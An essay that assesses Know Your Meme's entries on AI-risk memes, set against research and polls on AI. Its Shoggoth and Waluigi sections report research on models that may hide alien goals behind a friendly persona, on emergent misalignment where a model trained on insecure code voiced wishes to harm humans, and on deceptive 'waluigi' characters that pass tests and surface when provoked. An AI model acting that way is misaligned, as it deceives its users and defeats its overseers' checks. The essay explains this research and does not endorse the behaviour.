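Roose's article begins with a sticker on an AI executive's laptop, which the executive called "the most important meme in A.I." Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprints that opening and credits its picture to Know Your Meme rather than to an artist. Other publications had begun using the entry as a source, but its text had not changed.

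Three weeks after Roose's article, Farrell and Shalizi argued in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in *The Economist*, that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models. In *The Octopus Is Back* (2024), the historian Antoinette Burton traced the appeal of the creature's octopus-like form. A writer for UnHerd (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had named its Mythos model as a nod to the meme, but admitted that the company might not have intended this.

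Researchers have also turned the cartoon into a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic use "masked shoggoth" for the view that a language model has alien goals and only plays the part of a friendly assistant, so it could someday stop playing it. On the opposite view, the model is more like an operating system that runs a simulation of the assistant, and any goals belong to the simulated character.

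Their evidence is mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file. That counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because a creature with its own plans should show some sign of them outside the chat window.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message reporting a coin flip. Heads would lead to a task the model preferred, and tails to a harmful one it avoided. It continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about half, so the assistant's preferences had somehow affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle whether there is anything behind the mask or what it is like. That question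 is much closer to the artist's explanation than to Know Your Meme's.

### The Waluigi Effect

In Nintendo's *Super Mario* games, Waluigi is the sneering counterpart of Mario's brother Luigi. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* traces the AI meaning to 20 February 2023, when the Twitter user @kartographien named an idea that was already circulating. The user claimed that training a chatbot with RLHF to have some property makes it easier to prompt the chatbot into the exact opposite. This seemed to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been insulting its users that month.

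A screenshot in the entry shows that on 8 February @repligate compared chatbots' behavior to Carl Jung's "enantiodromia", the tendency of things to turn into their opposites. The editors date the name correctly, and careful readers can tell from the screenshot that the idea is older. In another screenshot, @kartographien warned that it was "early days, so we don't know for sure", but the editors left that caution out of their own text.

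The main source for the theory is Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted on LessWrong on 2 March 2023. Nardo imagines a chatbot instructed to play a character who hates croissants. A language model has been trained on many stories in which a character loudly obeys a strict rule and later turns out to be a rebel. It therefore treats the character as a mixture of two possibilities, a "luigi" who sincerely hates croissants and a "waluigi" who is pretending.

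Nardo adds that specifying a character takes a lot of information, but reversing one takes very little. Someone who knows that the heroes of *101 Dalmatians* are kind people who love dogs can guess what the villain will be like.

According to Know Your Meme's summary of Nardo's essay, RLHF tools "(such as Shoggoth With Smiley Face)" invariably also teach an AI the opposite of what its programmer wants. The part in brackets is wrong, because RLHF is the training method and the Shoggoth is a cartoon about it. Nardo doesn't present the meme as a tool, and the site's own Shoggoth entry describes the relationship correctly.

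"Invariably" is harder to judge. In the definition, Nardo claims only that the opposite becomes "easier to elicit". But in a passage about heroes and villains, just before a definition marked "half-joking", Nardo writes that specifying a luigi will "invariable summon a waluigi". Nardo also conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the chatbot acting as the waluigi, because a single rebellious remark shows that a polite character was pretending, but no amount of politeness can prove that it is sincere.

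Commenters tested that conjecture with a simple example. Suppose a luigi always says A, a waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A then doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. The probability of ever hearing a B is only 50 percent, because half the time the character is a luigi.

Others defended Nardo by noting that a chatbot can take only a limited amount of text into account. If the limit is ten remarks, the probability it assigns to the waluigi can never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a long enough conversation should produce a B. Nardo replied by offering to be "less dramatic" than in the essay and agreed that the change isn't inevitable, because a chatbot can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The editors' "invariably" has some basis in the essay, but it contradicts the definition and Nardo's later correction.

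### Does good training bring out the opposite?

Some theory now supports the meme. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats a language model as a blend of simpler agents, each of which is a probability distribution over possible outputs. It combines them by raising each agent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplying the results and rescaling them to add up to one. The paper proves that, in this model, bringing out a benevolent "Luigi" induces a hostile "Waluigi", and that drawing out the Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misbehavior more than strengthening the Luigi alone. The proof depends on the paper's assumptions and doesn't show how large the effect is in a real chatbot.

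Experiments have given better support to a related idea, that models contain ready-made bad characters. Marks and colleagues review studies of "emergent misalignment", in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began expressing a wish to harm humans. In one study, researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that largely controlled the bad behavior and also appeared when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. These experiments don't test Nardo's claim that good training makes bad behavior easier to bring out, because the training they used was itself bad.

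The most relevant evidence is against the Waluigi Effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training text cut its misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. After further training, models also scored lower on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy when their instructions described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. If good descriptions generally produced their opposites, the scores should have risen.

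That result is a bigger problem for Know Your Meme's definition than for Nardo's. The editors define the effect as an increase in the "odds" that an AI will do the opposite, and here the odds went down. Average scores can't rule out Nardo's version, in which the waluigi is a good liar that might pass such tests and appear only when somebody provokes it.

It also isn't clear that a model that goes wrong turns into the opposite of its intended character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questionnaires in character. After training on harmful data, the models chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when answering the same question in the same role. The paper concludes that such training can erode a model's ability to keep its characters apart, which is a messier failure than a switch from Luigi to Waluigi.

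## What can the entries tell us about public views of AI risk?

We can learn very little from the entries about what people believe. Know Your Meme's editors mostly record how widely a meme spread, using dates, platforms, view counts and likes. They identify some of the people who shared it, usually only by username. The editors work from posts rather than surveys, so we mostly have to guess what those people think about AI.

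### Page views

Each entry shows a running total of views. The table gives the totals for the four memes, Know Your Meme's general page on AI, and its entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023).

| Entry | Views | Date of the stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| AI / Artificial Intelligence | 95,364 | 20 September 2026 |
| Shoggoth with Smiley Face | 60,863 | 26 August 2026 |
| Paperclip Maximizer | 59,223 | 23 October 2026 |
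| Roko's Basilisk | 38,284 | 23 November 2025 |
| Waluigi Effect | 15,447 | 26 May 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5,929 | 18 December 2025 |

Older pages have had more time to collect views. The Shoggoth entry averaged roughly 1,500 views a month over about three and a half years, while the Basilisk entry averaged about 460 a month over seven years. The dates are also inexact, because a stored copy can be older than its labeled date. A copy of Know Your Meme's *Butlerian Jihad* dated April 2026 lists a page about the Studio Ghibli image craze as three days old, but that craze began in March 2025.

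None of these totals is large by the site's standards. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi*, the entry for the Nintendo character, had 274,225 views, about 18 times as many as the entry for the AI theory named after him. Know Your Meme's *Meme Of The Year* (2025), a poll page, received 104,714 views in about five weeks, more than the general AI entry had received in years.

People often open an encyclopedia page because they have seen something they don't understand, so a high view count may mean that a meme reached outsiders. It doesn't measure whether those readers left worried, amused or bored. One person who returns five times may count as five views. The site also affects its own traffic, since staff keep unconfirmed submissions off the front page, and the Yudkowsky page was still a submission.

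The entries rank differently by comments than by views. Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI* (2023) covers the letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The entry had 142 comments on only 6,265 views, whereas the Shoggoth entry had 17 comments on almost ten times as many views. Perhaps a policy proposal gives people more to argue about than a drawing does. But commenters are self-selected, so they, like the visitors, are not a representative sample of the public.

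The Search Interest charts add little evidence of public views. Google Trends sets the busiest point of a curve at 100, so a chart shows when interest peaked but not how many people searched. The Search Interest section of the Yudkowsky page contains only the word "Unavailable".

### Who liked the joke, and why?

A like seems closer to an opinion than a page view does, but it's often hard to tell what the person liked. Know Your Meme's Shoggoth entry includes a March 2023 post in which @BasedBeffJezos, a leading supporter of faster AI development, asked, "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" "Doomers" is a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Anyone who counted Shoggoth posts as signs of fear would include this one and its 198 likes, even though the post makes fun of that fear.

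The Butlerian Jihad entry has the same problem on a larger scale. In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the term refers to an ancient war that ended with a ban on thinking machines. People now use it as a joking name for slowing or stopping AI, an aim that Know Your Meme's editors associate with Yudkowsky. But the most popular post in the entry, with more than 60,000 likes, congratulates a *Dune* forum on banning AI-generated art. Another, with about 5,000, is a joke about the pillow salesman Mike Lindell suing "all machines", by which he meant voting machines.

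A reader comment under that entry is more informative than either post. The commenter doubts that a self-aware AI will ever set out to kill humanity, and worries instead that ordinary people will stop thinking for themselves while a tiny minority controls the AIs. The comment's score of +49 is small, but the voters were at least responding to an argument about AI.

### What does a newcomer learn?

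The site's March 2023 guide to the four memes describes them as jokes shared "within the AI community itself". That is roughly right, but the term covers engineers who build chatbots, researchers who worry about them, and hobbyists, while the memes came mainly from a small circle around LessWrong. A newcomer could therefore easily conclude that AI researchers in general take the Basilisk seriously.

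The guide's writer also asks whether readers have considered that a future AI "will travel back in time to curse everyone that doubted it". Roko's post contains no time travel, and he expected doubters to be safe. Someone who learns the time-travel version will reject the argument because time travel is impossible, and miss the better objection that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat.

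On paperclips, Know Your Meme's writer says Bostrom argued for teaching "AI ethics before we do anything else". This suggests that the machine misbehaves because nobody taught it right and wrong, but a paperclip maximizer could understand human ethics perfectly and still pursue only paperclips. The writer is more careful about the Waluigi Effect, calling it a theory and adding "supposedly", a caution missing from the entry.

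By about May 2025, the guide, which introduces all four ideas, had 8,199 views. Know Your Meme's *Why Are People Freaking Out About 'Rocco Basilico'* (2025) is about a pun on an executive's name and retells the Basilisk as Big Tech's "spooky campfire ghost story". It got more views than the guide, reaching 11,692 in about six months.

The general AI entry reaches far more people. Under the heading "Apocalyptic Scenarios", its editors describe the Basilisk, the paperclip maximizer and the 2023 pause letter. They then turn to people with "more short-term and realistic" worries about disinformation, job losses and "sinister humans using AI". "Realistic" is the editors' judgment, and they give no argument for it. Readers will take it to mean that experts have separated the serious concerns from science fiction, but experts disagree about which concerns are serious. The pause letter covered both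 kinds of worry, with questions about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

The same passage contrasts those worries with a fear of "intelligent robots rebelling against humanity". That fear fits *The Terminator* but not the paperclip maximizer, which is unsettling because it keeps pursuing the goal it has instead of rebelling.

Know Your Meme's editors also define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which an AI "is able to program itself". The term usually means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Self-programming is one way such a system might improve quickly, but plenty of narrower software can write code. The page gained more than 21,000 views between its November 2024 and November 2026 copies, but the latest dated event in the text is still the letter of March 2023.

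### The wrong name for friendly AI

The worst error is in the Yudkowsky entry. Its editors write that he popularized the idea that AI should be "benign and useful toward humans" from the start, and they call this idea "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The correct name is friendly AI, as in the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. AGI describes what a system can do, and an AGI might be friendly, hostile or indifferent.

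Someone who learns the word from this page will find news of a company racing to build AGI reassuring, but the general AI page describes AGI as the stage at which computers "may conclude they no longer need humans". The editors had better material in Know Your Meme's *AI Alignment*, which correctly describes a field concerned with making AI act "in accordance with human values and goals". That entry also shares two sentences about a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, almost word for word, with the page about him. It had only 2,093 views in January 2026, so few readers are likely to find its description.

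The page is also badly out of date about what Yudkowsky wants. In March 2023, a week after a staff writer created the page, he wrote in *Time* that the pause letter was "asking for too little" and that AI development should shut down. The site's entry on the letter quotes him, but his page, which an editor updated in February 2025, doesn't mention the article. It also omits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, though the stored copy may predate the book. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, points out that Yudkowsky has "dramatically changed his mind" since the early 2000s, and the entry barely conveys that change.

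Instead of all this, the editors describe a frame from the 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky makes a scared face with his hands by his head. Fans use it as a reaction image, and one of their posts got about 290 likes. The image belongs in a meme encyclopedia, but readers don't learn what he is alarmed about.

### The case for going faster

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster AI development. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, its central belief is that AI will bring a "post-scarcity technological utopia", a world with plenty for everyone. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on the philosopher Nick Land's accelerationism. Know Your Meme traces e/acc to a few Twitter users who took credit at the end of May 2022 for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys".

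The entry says little about why anyone would find this persuasive. Its like counts, given as totals after six or ten months, show that it was written in about April 2023. The editors mention that people weighed the "benefits and risks of AGI" but don't describe either. A fair summary would include the harm done by delay. If AI can cure diseases or end poverty, every year of waiting leaves people sick or poor who need not have been. Someone who fears extinction can answer that a late cure is better than no survivors, but that reply only works if the risk is large, and the two camps disagree about its size.

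A Know Your Meme guide to the term is less fair to the movement. Its writer says supporters believe AI will become "an all-powerful being" able to fix most of humanity's problems. The entry mentions abundance but not a being. One commenter under the guide concluded that "Reddit Atheists invented a new religion", which is a natural reaction to that wording. The only other comment is also hostile. So the site doesn't consistently favor the worried side. Its writers prefer the most colorful version of an idea, which makes both camps look stranger than they are.

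### New entries in 2025 and 2026

The site's later pages on unruly or unwelcome machines are mostly about irritation. Know Your Meme's *Clanker* covers a *Star Wars* insult for robots that went viral in mid-2025. In one TikTok video with more than 4.8 million views, a man shouts the word at a food delivery robot. In other jokes, fathers call their daughters' AI boyfriends clankers. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) called the word a contender for word of the summer. The entry doesn't mention extinction. By February 2026 it had 40,740 views, more than the Basilisk entry received in seven years.

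Know Your Meme's *Robophobia* describes the backlash against TikTok skits that transferred 1950s racism against Black Americans to robots in 2050, with names such as "George Droid". A post attacking one of these skits got 200,000 likes in a day, ten times as many as the skit had received in two weeks. Those likes are evidence about attitudes to racist humor rather than attitudes to AI.

Know Your Meme's *Moltbook* comes closest to the older AI-risk memes. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (chatbots that can carry out tasks in other software), in January 2026. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported on it under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans", but also noted that some people seemed to be posing as AIs. Know Your Meme was skeptical, and wrote that AI agents "are not autonomous" because people tell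 them what to post.

Li (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, tested how much of the activity was human. The software activates the agents on a regular cycle, so an agent left alone posts at steady intervals, while instructions from a person disrupt the pattern. In a set of 91,792 posts, Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied relative to their average length, and checked the results against other signs such as content and ownership. Li found that the stories about conscious or hostile agents were "overwhelmingly human-driven". That supports the editors' skepticism about the panic, but the method depends on some agents posting without a fresh human prompt, so "not autonomous" is an overstatement.

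The popular posts in the entry are jokes. One, which got more than 61,000 likes in two days, mocks the alarm by describing a programmer who tells a language model to pretend to be alive and is horrified when it says it is. Another, with 19,000 likes, came from an e/acc account. By late April 2026 the entry had only 4,439 views. Know Your Meme's entry *Your AI Slop Bores Me*, about a game named after a complaint about low-quality AI output, had almost ten times as many.

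### What polls find

Pollsters ask a chosen sample of people a fixed question, and the answers look quite different from the memes. In recent US surveys, most adults say AI is developing too fast, and far fewer say too slowly. Most also say they are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and negative views of AI are more common than positive ones.

Concern about survival is therefore common among Americans, well beyond the in-group that the 2023 guide described. Few of them can have got that concern from Know Your Meme. Even if every view of the Shoggoth entry had come from a different American adult, the entry would have reached fewer than one in 4,000 of them.

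The polls also have gaps. People may say they are "somewhat concerned" about a danger they rarely think about. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of extinction, a lost job, or a delivery robot blocking the sidewalk. Memes can suggest which images are in circulation, and the insult for robots outdrew the Basilisk, but we can't use the site to link an image to a poll answer.

The entries also don't show whether a meme changes anyone's mind. Goujon and Ricci studied the Shoggoth's fame among AI professionals and enthusiasts by collecting posts, which can't show what readers believed before and after they saw the picture. A direct test would be to show the drawing to a random half of a group and then ask everyone the same question about AI and human survival. Neither Goujon and Ricci nor the site's editors ran one.
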